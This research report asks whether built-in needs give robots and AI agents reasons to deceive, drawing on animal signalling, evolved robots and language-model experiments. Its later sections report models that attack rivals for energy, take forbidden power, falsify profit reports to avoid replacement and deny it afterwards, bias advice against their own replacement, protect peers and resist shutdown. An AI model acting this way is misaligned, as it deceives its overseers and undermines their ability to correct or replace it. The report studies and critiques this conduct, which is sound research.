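The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, deceives sceptical listeners by mixing false alarms with true ones. It follows other animals around the Kalahari and warns them of real predators, but now and then it gives a false alarm and steals the food they drop. Flower (2014), in *Flexible alarm mimicry in drongos*, reports 688 attempted thefts by 64 drongos over 847.5 hours of observation. Stolen food made up 23 per cent of what the birds ate.

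Each drongo has between 9 and 32 alarm calls, many copied from other species. In playback tests on pied babblers, birds that drongos often rob, the babblers' reaction weakened when they heard the same false alarm three times, but did not weaken when the third call was different. Wild drongos seem to exploit this. They were more likely to switch calls after a failed theft than after a successful one, and when they switched after a failure, they were more likely to get the food.

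A drongo could do all this without thinking about what babblers believe, because it could have learned which noises are followed by food. Wheeler suggests the same for the capuchins, but also offers a simpler explanation. Low-ranking monkeys may be stressed when they are near food they can't reach, and the stress may make them call. The false alarm would then be a by-product of an internal state rather than a tactic, even though it helps the caller get food.

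The studies also leave open whether a hungrier animal deceives more, which is the question that matters most for homeostatic drives. Wheeler predicted that monkeys would give more false alarms when less food was on offer. Instead, eight monkeys called more when there were over ten bananas and three called more when there were ten or fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of bananas on a platform also doesn't measure how hungry the monkeys were.

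### What carries over to machines

These models apply to a robot only by analogy, since it has no relatives and isn't shaped by natural selection. Here *r* corresponds to the strength of the empathic coupling between the robot's drive and the man's needs, and the cost of signalling corresponds to fees or to audits that punish false requests. The value of the resource to a healthy beneficiary is what the robot gains from charge it could do without. If the robot has only a task, and enough charge to do it, that value is zero and it has no reason to lie at any *r*. A drive to stay charged raises the value to something like 0.2, and in the game's terms that increase is the new incentive to deceive.

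Unlike relatedness, coupling can differ in each direction. The robot could be built to care about the man even if he doesn't care about it. Coupling also works only if the robot measures the man's loss correctly. If he loses 0.3 by waiting for dinner, but the robot tracks only his hunger and registers a loss of 0.1, then even with *r* at 1 the robot has a net gain of 0.1 from asking when it doesn't need to.

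A more direct remedy is to let the man see the robot's battery level. The game is difficult only because the beneficiary's condition is private. A donor who could observe it would give only to the needy, so a false request would achieve nothing. Chisausky and colleagues argue that a signal is truly unfakable only if it directly reveals the quality in question, and that many supposedly unfakable signals, such as the deep roar of a big stag, are only very hard to fake. A charge level displayed by the robot's own software can also be faked if the robot can tamper with its gauge. A meter that the robot cannot alter comes much closer to being unfakable.

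Even a perfect meter would only stop a robot from lying about its charge. It could still lie about other things, as the drongo does when it gives a false alarm about a hawk. A robot whose meter shows 40 per cent could still get to its charger by falsely telling the man that his daughter had phoned and wanted to eat with him later. Being able to read the robot's needs does help him in one respect, because he can see when it has a motive to invent something.

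The analogy is limited because the donors differ in what they can do and what they want. A parent bird can't inspect its chick's hunger drive or weaken it, whereas a developer can inspect a robot, retrain it or remove the drive. A parent also has a stake in its chick's survival, but people may have no such stake in a machine's. If the man can replace the robot cheaply, he may value its condition at less than the 0.375 needed to make an honest request worth granting. An honest request would then fail, and the robot would do better to lie about something he does care about, such as his dinner.

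Retraining removes the incentive only if it changes the drive or the coupling. If developers only penalise the lies they catch, the robot could switch to other lies, much as a drongo may change its false alarm call after a failed theft. An audit that checks only the robot's battery reports, for example, could teach it to lie about something else.

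## Simulated agents and robots trained or evolved to survive

With simulated agents, a researcher can change a drive and keep everything else the same. Some experiments test when an agent with its own needs will feed a hungry partner. In others, robots compete for food while researchers record the signals the robots send one another.

### Feeding a hungry partner

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, simulated an experiment in which two capuchin monkeys sit on either side of a mesh and only one of them has food. (Man also co-wrote the proposal for feeling machines with Damasio.) In the simulation, two agents take the monkeys' places. At each step, the feeder either eats or passes food to its partner, which can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping at each step, and low energy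 stays low until the agent gets food. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

The feeder's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, so a drop in energy raises the drive by 2.94. Eating guarantees high energy at the next step and passing food never does, so a feeder whose reward depends only on its own drive always does best to eat.

Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of feeder, with 20 training runs for each. The first had only its own drive. The second could also see its partner's energy. The third could not see it, but half of the partner's drive counted as part of the feeder's own:

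D = D(feeder) + 0.5 × D(partner)

This is empathic coupling. The fourth feeder had both the coupling and the view of its partner's energy.

The two uncoupled feeders rarely passed food, and their runs stayed short throughout training. Both coupled feeders kept the pair going for long periods, in runs capped at 2,000 steps. The coupled feeder that couldn't see its partner's energy passed food so often that the partner was oversupplied, while the one that could see it passed food mainly when the partner was low. Seeing the partner's energy therefore made help more accurate, but only when coupling had already given the feeder a reason to help.

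If the feeder's energy is high and its partner's is low, passing food lowers the feeder's combined drive by 1.47, half of 2.94, but the 0.1 chance that its own energy drops raises that drive by 0.29 on average. Looking one step ahead, the feeder should help at any coupling weight above 0.1. Biologists know this calculation as Hamilton's rule, which predicts that altruism will spread when the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the altruist's loss. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) found that altruism in simulated foraging robots depended on the same three quantities.

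It is not very surprising that an agent rewarded for its partner's recovery will feed its partner. The failures are more informative, because Christov-Moore and colleagues expect vulnerable agents to look after whatever they depend on. The feeder did depend on its partner in one sense, since the run ended for both if the partner starved. But a feeder that eats at every step stays at its best level and earns no further reward, so it loses no reward when the run ends. If a designer penalized that ending, even an uncoupled feeder would have a selfish reason to help, so the experiment doesn't rule out care that grows from dependence.

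A harder version comes closer to testing this. Two agents moved around a field, and either could collect food and give it to the other. An agent could not move if its energy fell below a threshold, and random accidents could also immobilise it, so each might need the other's help. Uncoupled agents still did not learn to help, whether or not they could see each other's energy. In one run with coupled agents, one agent fetched food for its immobile partner, which could then move again.

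Even so, a future rescue was worth little to these agents. Each agent had an accident about once every 2,000 steps, and the training discounted rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a rescue at its next accident was worth only about a twentieth of an immediate one. More patient agents, or agents that broke down more often, might learn to help each other for selfish reasons.

### Reading another agent's distress

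The simulator gave all these agents accurate information about their partners. In a 2025 follow-up, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, the feeder had to infer its partner's energy from an outward display, much as a parent bird reads a chick's begging. The same fixed network turned each agent's energy into a display of five numbers, so the feeder could learn what its own displays meant and use that to read its partner's. The part of the feeder that did this is called the decoder.

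The follow-up tested this in a row of five positions, where the feeder had to carry food from one end to a trapped partner at the other. The figures are the average number of steps both agents stayed alive when the decoder had learned from the feeder's own states and when it was left at its random starting values.

| What the feeder had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| A view of the display only | 356 | 368 |
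| A view of the decoded energy only | 342 | 295 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Coupling and a view of the display | 2,625 | 1,125 |
| Coupling and a view of the decoded energy | 2,812 | 1,182 |

Each agent lost 0.003 units of energy per step, and a run ended if either agent's energy fell to −1. A partner that started at its setpoint of zero and never ate would last about 333 steps. The uncoupled feeders' partners lasted about that long, so seeing their partners' distress made practically no difference to how the feeders behaved.

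The last column surprised the researchers. Coupled feeders kept their partners alive for a long time even with a decoder that had learned nothing, though results varied widely from run to run. The effect did not appear in the simpler feeding experiment, and the researchers suggest it is related to energy being continuous in the second experiment. A plausible explanation is that an untrained decoder misestimates the partner's energy but still produces a number that changes when the partner eats, and the feeder earns reward by changing it.

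A coupled feeder responds to its reading of the partner's display, not to the partner's actual energy. If the partner could choose its display, it could get food by looking hungrier than it was. An uncoupled feeder would ignore the display. Coupling may make an agent kinder, but it also gives others a reason to deceive it. In these experiments the partner couldn't fake its display, because the display was a fixed function of its energy.

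### Robots that hide their food

Robots that could choose their signals learned to mislead. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) placed groups of ten simulated robots in an arena three metres square. A food source and a poison source both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. For every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost a point if it was at the poison. Each robot could also switch on a blue light, visible to the others, without losing points.

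A small network with 30 adjustable connections controlled each robot. The settings of those connections served as the robot's genes, and the most successful fifth of robots supplied the genes for the next generation, with some mutation and mixing. After 500 generations, the researchers transferred evolved networks to real robots, which behaved like the simulated ones.

Only eight of the ten robots in a group could fit around the food at once, so a robot that advertised the food risked losing its place. Whether advertising was worth that risk depended on how related the robots were and how they were selected. The robots in a group were either genetically identical or unrelated, and selection favoured either the best individual robots or the best whole groups. Floreano and colleagues ran all four combinations, with 20 separate populations for each.

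Useful signals evolved in three of the four conditions. When identical robots were selected as a group, robots in 12 populations evolved to light up near the food and those in eight evolved to light up near the poison. The food signallers did better, scoring about 260 on average, compared with 197 for the poison signallers. Useful signals also evolved when identical robots were selected individually and when unrelated robots were selected as groups, so either kind of common interest was enough.

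Unrelated robots selected as individuals instead tended to switch on their lights far from the food. In 17 of the 20 populations, other robots were still drawn to blue light, and their groups collected less food than groups whose lights the researchers had disabled. Floreano and colleagues suggest that early robots lit up at random, but most of the blue light was at the food because robots gathered there. Following the light therefore helped robots find food. Once others followed it, a robot could reduce the crowd at the food by shining its light elsewhere.

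This meets the test for deception that Chen and colleagues borrowed from animal signalling, because the followers respond reasonably to a cue that has usually been reliable, and the sender gains from their mistake. The robot turns its light on or off according to a weighted sum of ten inputs, without any planning. *After 150 years of watching*, a review of artificial agents in animal behaviour research, concludes from the experiment that deception alone is weak evidence of how sophisticated a mind is, and that researchers should compare how complex the deception is and how many contexts it works in.

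In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) looked more closely at the unrelated robots. In one set of populations, every robot had to emit light at random half the time. The light continued to reveal where the food was, and the robots became steadily more attracted to it. In the other set, the robots' use of light could evolve. The information in the light peaked at generation 16 and then fell sharply. From about generation 52, the robots were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

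The robots never became completely secretive. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent never lit up at the food, but 11.2 per cent lit up for more than half their time there. Some kept shining because hiding a signal helps a robot only while others act on it. As the light carried less information, robots responded to it less, so a robot lost less by shining at the food. Selection against shining became too weak to remove the shining robots that mutation kept producing.

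To test the role of mutation, Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate a hundredfold from generation 250. Light emission near the food fell by a third, but blue light remained just as informative. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots were also better at finding food, so more of them gathered there, and the light they did emit still revealed its location. Individual robots can therefore signal less near food without making it harder to locate from the group's light.

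### Whether a score for food is a need

The robots competed for food but had no equivalent of hunger. They had no internal supply that ran down, no amount of food was enough, and every point was worth the same. This report treats a score for time spent at the food as a task rather than a homeostatic drive. The experiments therefore show that competition can select for concealment without any such drive.

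A setpoint might even have made these robots more open. Each trial lasted 1,200 time steps, so ten robots feeding throughout would have needed 12,000 steps at the food in total, but there was room for only 9,600. If each robot were full after 600 steps, the group would need only 6,000. The robots might still crowd the food at the start, but a full robot would lose nothing by revealing the food to others. If there were too little food to fill every robot, a drive could have the opposite effect, because under a squared drive the hungriest robots would gain the most by keeping others away. Whether a need encourages concealment in such a group probably depends on how scarce the resource is.

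### A text adventure with survival as the goal

*The Odyssey of the Fittest* (Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2025) tested whether agents that aim to survive behave less ethically as danger increases. The language model GPT-4o wrote short adventure scenes, each with four options, and labelled each option by whether the player would survive it. Three agents estimated their chances of surviving each option and chose on that basis. Two were small neural networks, one improved by simulated evolution and the other by a statistical fitting method, and the third was GPT-4o itself.

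The agents played 500 scenes at each of three danger levels, 2, 5 and 8 out of 10, and then 300 more across all the levels. GPT-4o also scored how ethical each choice was, using a chart that gave love 100, honesty 92, neutrality 50, dishonesty 7 and selfishness 0. These scores did not count toward the agents' reward.

Waldner and Miikkulainen conclude that the agents traded ethics for survival as danger rose, but the evidence is shaky because the results differ between versions of the paper. In one version, ethics scores fell as danger rose for the fitted network (correlation −0.74) and GPT-4o (−0.88), while the evolved network's fall was not statistically significant. In the July 2025 version, only GPT-4o's scores changed significantly with danger, and they rose slightly.

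Even a clear fall in ethics scores would be hard to interpret. The storyteller had instructions to make ethical choices generally harder to reconcile with immediate survival at higher danger levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average ethics score of the options that led to survival fell from 0.78 at the lowest danger level to 0.63 at the highest, while the score of the fatal options rose from 0.65 to 0.79. A player that picked survivable options at random would therefore have looked less ethical as the game went on, because the options had changed. Among the evolved networks, skill at predicting survival did not correlate significantly with ethics at any stage.

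No agent played the same scenes with a different goal, such as finding treasure, so the study also cannot show whether the survival goal created a new incentive. A player in this game either survives or doesn't, with no internal level to regulate. The ethics score combines many faults, so a player that abandons a companion and one that lies to a companion can both score close to zero. The study is better evidence that an objective that ignores ethics can lead to unethical actions than evidence about how a homeostatic drive affects honesty.

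### Agents with needs that can send false signals

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives homeostatic agents a way to signal and counts how often their signals are false, which is the largest gap in the evidence on built-in needs. Yoshida and Man's agents had needs but couldn't control what they displayed, and the robots in Lausanne controlled their lights but had no needs. Older simulations, such as those in de Bourcier and Wheeler's *Aggressive Signaling Meets Adaptive Receiving*, also let signalling strategies evolve among artificial animals that competed for food.

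Among recent studies, *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents* (Nunley, 2026) comes closest to testing whether homeostatic drives create incentives to deceive. Pairs of agents had to reach the right kind of cover before a predator struck. Only one agent in each pair received a warning about which kind was safe, so the other had to rely on its partner's calls. But the two were clones, and evolution selected them for surviving together, so neither had anything to gain by misleading the other. They also had no internal level to keep near a setpoint.

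Nunley's agents could hear their own calls, and 22 of the 112 that survived perfectly relied on this to keep moving to safety. When Nunley stopped the agents hearing themselves, this group's survival score fell from 1 to 0.40, compared with 0.90 for agents that called only after reaching cover. An agent can therefore use a call to help control its own behaviour. An agent that gives a false alarm might be doing the same, much as Wheeler suggested that stress might make capuchins call. Anyone who runs the missing experiment could check for this by stopping the agent from hearing itself, or by removing the listener, and seeing whether the false signals continue.

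The feeding experiment would need only a small change to test for deception. Suppose the partner has a drive like the feeder's and can choose its display, and both agents have high energy. If the partner pretends its energy is low and the feeder believes it, the partner gains 0.29 by avoiding a 0.1 chance of running low. The feeder takes on that risk and loses 0.29, but gets back about 0.15 through the coupling. The lie thus benefits the partner and harms the feeder, as in the Sir Philip Sidney game. If the partner were fully coupled to the feeder in return, it would gain nothing by lying. A partner with no drive and a task that didn't depend on its energy would also gain nothing, so it could serve as the control.

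Such an experiment would still use small networks, which learn a useful lie only by trying it by chance and being rewarded. A capable planner could work out a lie it had never tried. It could also foresee that people would stop believing it or retrain it, and so decide to be honest. We can't tell from small networks which would happen more often.

Language models plan to some extent, and they readily mislead rivals even without homeostatic needs. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent knew the true values of a set of targets and reported them to a rival that chose first. The agent gave false values in 72 of 128 reports, overstating the value of poor targets so that the rival would take them. *Evolving Deception* (2026) let language-model agents revise their strategies after competing. When the rules did not mention deception, GPT-5's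 win rate rose from 0.06 to 0.48, and its score on the study's measure of deception rose from 0.64 to 0.78. To test whether a need makes such agents less honest, researchers would have to start with a situation in which the agents are mostly truthful, because a need could add little deception where they already lie often.

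## Language models told that they need energy or face replacement

Between August 2025 and April 2026, two groups of researchers told language models that the models' energy was running down, and two other groups told models that they faced replacement. These needs were only described in prompts, so the studies can show whether a few sentences about survival change what a model does. They provide less evidence about honesty because only one study counted lies.

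### Energy that runs out

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents based on eight language models into a grid world resembling Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents compete for resources. Agents used 1 unit of energy per step when standing still and 2 when moving, and gained 50 from an energy source. An agent that ran out of energy died. The researchers explained these rules in the prompt and listed the possible actions, including sharing energy and killing another agent to take its energy, but gave the agents no goal.

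In the harshest test, published in August 2025 like the rest, two agents stood side by side with 20 units each and no energy source anywhere. GPT-4o attacked its neighbour in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83 per cent of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 17 per cent. (All these percentages are multiples of one-sixth, so each probably represents only six trials.)

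Masumori and Ikegami didn't measure deception, and killing a neighbour is not itself deceptive. Some attackers were open about what they were doing. One sent its neighbour the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

It is also hard to tell how much of the violence came from the need for energy. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents sometimes attacked in a larger world with plenty of energy sources, but that world differed in too many other ways to serve as a control. A better control would keep the two agents and the option to attack but drop the rule that an agent dies at zero energy.

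Another of their tests did compare the same task with and without a threat. The agents had 20 steps to fetch treasure from the north of the grid. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When poison lay across the path, and the prompt warned that stepping on it would soon kill an agent, compliance fell to 33 per cent for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

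Masumori and Ikegami conclude that self-preservation can override a task. I'm not sure the test shows this. The models that always complied advanced about 7 squares on average when there was poison, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, so the poison may have killed them before they reached the treasure. If so, even an agent that cared only about the treasure had little reason to try to reach it.

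A month later, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) varied the need itself in *Survival at Any Cost?*. They ran four copies of the same model together for 13 turns. Each copy lost 1 unit of power per turn and needed 12.5 to last to the end. It could draw on a small shared battery, or take 10 units at a time from a city grid, which the prompt made off-limits because it powered hospitals and homes. The prompt also made survival the agents' primary goal, whereas the Sugarscape agents had no explicit goal.

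The agents started with 10, 15 or 30 units. Only those that started with 10 needed more, and all four could survive if each took 2.5 units from the shared battery. The table gives the share of turns that two of the worst offenders spent taking power from the forbidden grid, first in the basic version and then with added messages about guilt and satisfaction.

| Starting power | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini with messages | Qwen 2.5 72B | Qwen with messages |
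|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 47% | 9% | 37% | 6% |
| 15 | 65% | 12% | 53% | 10% |
| 10 | 69% | 15% | 60% | 13% |

Both models broke the rule more often when they had less power, but they broke it a great deal when they had more than twice what they needed. Most of the increase also came before there was any real shortage. Going from 30 units to 15 added 18 percentage points for Gemini and 16 for Qwen, while going from 15 to 10, where the need became real, added only 4 and 7. (Part of the reason may be a low-power warning that appeared below 5 units, which an agent starting with 15 would see near the end even though it was going to survive.)

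Scarcity significantly changed the behaviour of five of the 11 models. Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly used the grid at any level of scarcity. Because the law-abiding models avoided the grid, their agents relied on the shared battery, and about half of them died in the scarce condition because they failed to divide it properly.

So the described need made some models behave worse, though it explains less than half of what they did. Their misconduct was again not deception. The agents could message one another, but Mohammadi and Yavari counted the messages without checking whether they were true.

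The guilt and satisfaction signals were also text. After an agent used the grid, its next prompt included a line about feeling a strong sense of guilt and an impulse to put things right. Sharing power, or just going to the table where agents could share it, added a line about satisfaction. Mohammadi and Yavari present this as an internal moral compass. In this report's terms, it is a described feeling that opposes a described need, and the line about an impulse to put things right is close to an instruction.

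They also tried putting similar words into the prompt permanently. For Qwen in the scarce condition, this cut the average number of violations per run from 31.3 to 20.8, whereas the messages that arrived after each violation cut it to 6.9. Adding a record of past guilt brought it down to 3.9. The large advantage of the later messages didn't hold generally. Gemini committed about as many violations with the permanent words (8.5) as with the later messages (8.2), and when power was abundant, both models did better with the permanent words.

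### Whether the models stop when they have enough

An agent with a homeostatic drive should stop seeking a resource once it reaches its setpoint. Qwen's agents did not, and kept taking forbidden power when they already had 30 units. In the Sugarscape world, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o agents went on exploring.

Neither study properly tests whether a model keeps to a setpoint, because extra energy did an agent no harm in either world. A proper test would tell a model to hold a quantity at, say, 50, make 70 as bad as 30, and check over many steps whether the model stops at 50. The tests of bounded goals proposed by Pihlakas and Pyykkö would suit this better than a survival game. This matters for safety because the arguments for bounded needs assume that an agent stops seeking more once it reaches the bound. A language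 model told to keep its charge at 80 per cent might keep collecting charge past that level.

### False profits

The best evidence on deception comes from *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, March 2026), in which language models managed a company's finances. Each model read the year's accounts, calculated the profit and reported it to the board. In the prompt, the researchers warned each model that the board would keep it if the company made money and replace it after consecutive losses. They also included a secret note that nobody would monitor what the model did to the raw accounts.

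Lu and colleagues ran four models five times each, which gives 20 reports for every year.

| Year | Company's true result | False reports out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Profit | 0 |
| 2021 | Profit | 0 |
| 2022 | Loss | 7 |
| 2023 | Loss | 10 |
| 2024 | Loss | 14 |

Reporting a false profit meets the test for deception, at least inside the fiction, because the model had calculated a loss, the board had good reason to believe the report, and the false profit let the model keep its post. In many cases the model also altered the accounts to match. In its written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its motive as "I had to, or I would have been decommissioned." When the researchers later asked models that had falsified reports whether they had changed the data, GLM-4.5 admitted it, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 denied it.

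The models were honest in the good years, so the design doesn't start with agents that already lie. But it has no condition in which the company makes losses and the board doesn't threaten to replace anyone, and only that condition would settle whether the threat caused the false reports. A model might instead invent a profit to please the board, or because it takes a secret note about unmonitored accounts as a hint. The rise from 7 false reports to 14 is consistent with an effect of the threat, which concerned consecutive losses. It is also consistent with a model keeping up a lie it has already told, because all five years belonged to one conversation.

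In one follow-up, Lu and colleagues changed the incentive by warning the models that the board would also dismiss them for acting unfairly. GLM-4.5 stopped falsifying reports, but Qwen3 still did so in 20 per cent of runs, DeepSeek in 80 per cent and Gemini in all of them. Gemini may still respond to incentives, because the note about unmonitored accounts remained, and a penalty has little force if the model expects to escape it.

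The same paper also reports a much larger test, which provides weaker evidence. The test presents 1,000 scenarios in which an AI system can either obey the rules and face shutdown or save itself by harming people. Each model had to give two answers, one to show to users and one that nobody would see. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9 per cent of the answers for users and 92.7 per cent of the hidden ones.

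I would not read much into the 92.7 per cent, because asking for a secret answer alongside a public one encourages the model to make them differ. When Lu and colleagues asked three smaller models for a single answer, Llama 3.1 8B chose the harmful option 4.1 per cent of the time, compared with 45.9 per cent in its hidden answers. Qwen3-8B chose it 8.2 per cent of the time, compared with 25.8 per cent. Here too, every scenario contained a threat to the model, so there were no threat-free scenarios for comparison.

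However, the prompt could strengthen the effect. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 8.2 to 46.4 per cent when the prompt included a passage that stressed the model's mission and called a shut-down model a useless entity. Stressing the model's value to society raised the rate only to 14.6 per cent. This looks more like an instrumental motive than a wish to survive for its own sake, although the first passage mixed the two.

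Lu and colleagues also prompted three small models to answer with and without self-preservation, and used the difference in each model's activations to define a self-preservation direction. Activations lay further along this direction when a model chose the harmful option. Steering Qwen3-8B along it raised the rate of harmful choices from 8.8 to 29.2 per cent, and steering the other way lowered the rate to 3.1 per cent. The same steering changed the rate by about one percentage point in the other two models. Stronger steering often made Qwen3-8B repeat itself endlessly. The direction therefore offers some control over one model's choices, but it doesn't show that the model needs anything, just as the pain-like directions that other researchers have looked for don't show that models feel pain.

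### The same upgrade seen from both sides

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., April 2026) reports the best-controlled of the four studies. A model was shown the test scores of two AI systems, one in use and one proposed as its replacement, and asked whether the company should switch. The replacement always scored higher on average, by up to 5 percentage points. The model judged each case twice, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of the replacement.

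The sign of bias is a reversal, in which the model recommends keeping the old system when it plays that system but replacing it when it plays the newcomer. Recommending the old system is not enough to show bias, because a company might sensibly decline a small upgrade. Across 1,000 cases, 13 of the 23 models reversed themselves more than 40 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent that random answers would produce. A version of Grok 4 without reasoning did so in 77.7 per cent of cases, GPT-5.2-Chat in 61.3 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 3.5 per cent.

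A reversal could mean that the newcomer oversells itself, so Migliarini and colleagues added a judge with no stake in the decision. This is close to a comparison that the other studies lack, in which the model does the same task without the need. On a scale from −1 (complete disagreement) to +1 (complete agreement), the instruction-following version of Qwen3-30B agreed with the neutral judge at +0.73 when it played the newcomer and −0.36 when it played the old system. The threat of replacement therefore distorted its advice. When the scores were nearly equal, neutral judges also tended to keep the old system, so some of the reluctance to replace it was ordinary caution.

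The biased answers often included reasons that were not in the prompt, such as the cost of integrating a new system. In one published example, the model noted in its reasoning that the new system was better on every measure, then listed arguments it could make for staying. This comes close to deception, but switching systems does have a cost, and the study counted reversals rather than invented reasons. It shows that describing a threat biases a model's advice, but nobody has counted how much of that bias involves false statements.

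Some of the bias probably comes from the role the question seems to give the model. The question was often whether the company should "keep using you", which sounds like a request to argue one's own case. Telling the Qwen model to put the company's interests before its personal ones cut its reversal rate from 76.6 to 48.3 per cent, and telling it to accept replacement cut the rate to 32.1 per cent. Reasoning before answering also lowered the rate, which for Qwen3-8B was 41.6 per cent with reasoning and 85.6 per cent without.

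Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored low for bias in its own favour, but it also deferred when it shouldn't have. When Migliarini and colleagues used real systems' published results, Sonnet agreed to be replaced by nearly any system, including those with worse scores. A model that always defers will never show bias in its own favour, but it will give bad advice. Similarly, a care robot that never asked to charge would run out of power while serving dinner.

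### Resistance without a need

Models also misbehave when the prompt gives them no need. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) found that all eight models they tested sometimes acted against their instructions, in some cases deceptively, to protect another model from shutdown, though nobody had asked them to protect it. The models did this most for partners that had cooperated with them, but also for uncooperative ones.

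Fortune (2026) reported in April that the researchers' suggested explanations include patterns learned from human data and a general aversion to harming other agents. *Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026), a later replication, repeated the main experiments on five of the eight models and found the same pattern of behaviour, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the threatened model with a human employee who would lose their job. Across four models, the employee received about as much protection as the AI had, which favours a more general explanation over loyalty among machines. A robot with a maternal drive might similarly lie to serve someone else's needs.

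Unfinished work can have a similar effect. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that, in more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, several models sometimes interfered with a shutdown so they could complete a simple task. Some did so in up to 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

Researchers disagree about why models resist shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main goal. It stopped resisting once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. The earlier post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025) had reported that clearer instructions reduced resistance without always ending it.

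A small replication from a December 2025 project sprint run by BlueDot, a training organisation, supports Google DeepMind's conclusion. OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with the original prompt and in none of 100 with the clarified one. But a model that resists 2 per cent of the time would still show no resistance in about 13 per cent of 100-run tests. Thorstad cites a 2 per cent rate for Grok 4 under the strongest instruction. Under a milder clarification, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of trials.

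I think unclear priorities explain most of the resistance, but "ambiguity" overstates how unclear the instructions were. The prompt that o4-mini disobeyed asked it to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", which covers exactly this situation. Thorstad's stronger objection is that most of the 13 models resisted much less than the worst three, and that the task involved no significant harm.

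Both sides attribute the behaviour to the task. If a model will resist shutdown to finish some arithmetic, a model that resists after reading that its energy is low may only be trying to finish its work. To support a claim about needs, an experimenter would have to run the same unfinished task with and without the line about energy, then repeat both with no task left to finish.

### Acting out survival stories

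Language models are trained on many stories about people and machines that fight to stay alive. Masumori and Ikegami think their agents' behaviour comes from such text, in which humans constantly reason about survival. Heylighen made a similar point about models' statements that they would resist being switched off. The objection is that a model with low energy in its prompt matches the prompt to a familiar kind of story and continues it.

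When Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence telling GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game, its attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved as before. Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's restraint as a sign that its attacks without that sentence reflected a genuine survival instinct. But the sentence could equally have led the model to tell a gentler kind of story. With about six trials per condition, I don't think the result can show which explanation is right.

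The usual reply is that the conduct matters whatever its source, and for anyone who deploys these systems, that is right. A board that receives a false profit figure is just as badly misled if the model was playing a desperate employee. This is a good reason to keep threats of dismissal out of prompts.

This evidence is weaker when applied to homeostatic drives, because training can reward a lie for the relief it brings only if the need is built in. A model might behave well in a survival game because it recognises a test, and still learn to lie once lying brought real relief. Migliarini and colleagues checked for this kind of recognition by suppressing it in two models. Neither became more biased, which suggests that awareness of the test had not been hiding much bias in those models.

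A need that a language model is told about can also be real. A model that controls a robot, for example, reads its battery level as text, so "battery at 5 per cent" can describe a real limit.

These results may not hold for current models. The newest models in the four survival studies date from late 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated any of those studies on models from late 2026. The peer-preservation replication added one newer model, Kimi K3, which also protected its peers. Trends from older models are a poor guide. In Migliarini and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1-Chat reversed itself in 20.3 per cent of cases, and its immediate successor, GPT-5.2-Chat, in 61.3 per cent.

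## Language models with artificially induced distress

Researchers can also change a model's internal state without writing anything in its prompt. Lu and colleagues did this by steering a model along a self-preservation direction, and others have done it with pain. In September 2026, one pain experiment led to headlines about AI models that hurt people to relieve their own distress. If those headlines were right, distress could give a model a motive to deceive, much as hunger can.

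### How to steer a model towards distress

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction in models' activations that is associated with pain, so that they could steer along it. They wrote 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories described pain, including injury, grief, humiliation and repeated failure. The other five were controls that each resembled pain in one respect, such as fear, anger or harmless bodily sensations.

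They ran every sentence through the model, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted:

direction = average for pain sentences − average for control sentences

Much of what pain shares with fear or bad news cancels out in the subtraction. Tagliabue and colleagues then removed the patterns along which the control sentences varied most. To steer the model, they added what was left to its activations as it ran:

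steered activations = original activations + *c* × direction

The number *c* sets the strength of the steering. Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged 5 and 3 for the pain sentences and 1 and 2 for the controls. The direction would be the difference, (4, 1). Steering with *c* at 0.5 would add (2, 0.5), turning activations of (2, 2) into (4, 2.5). Real models have thousands of activations in each layer, but the arithmetic is the same.

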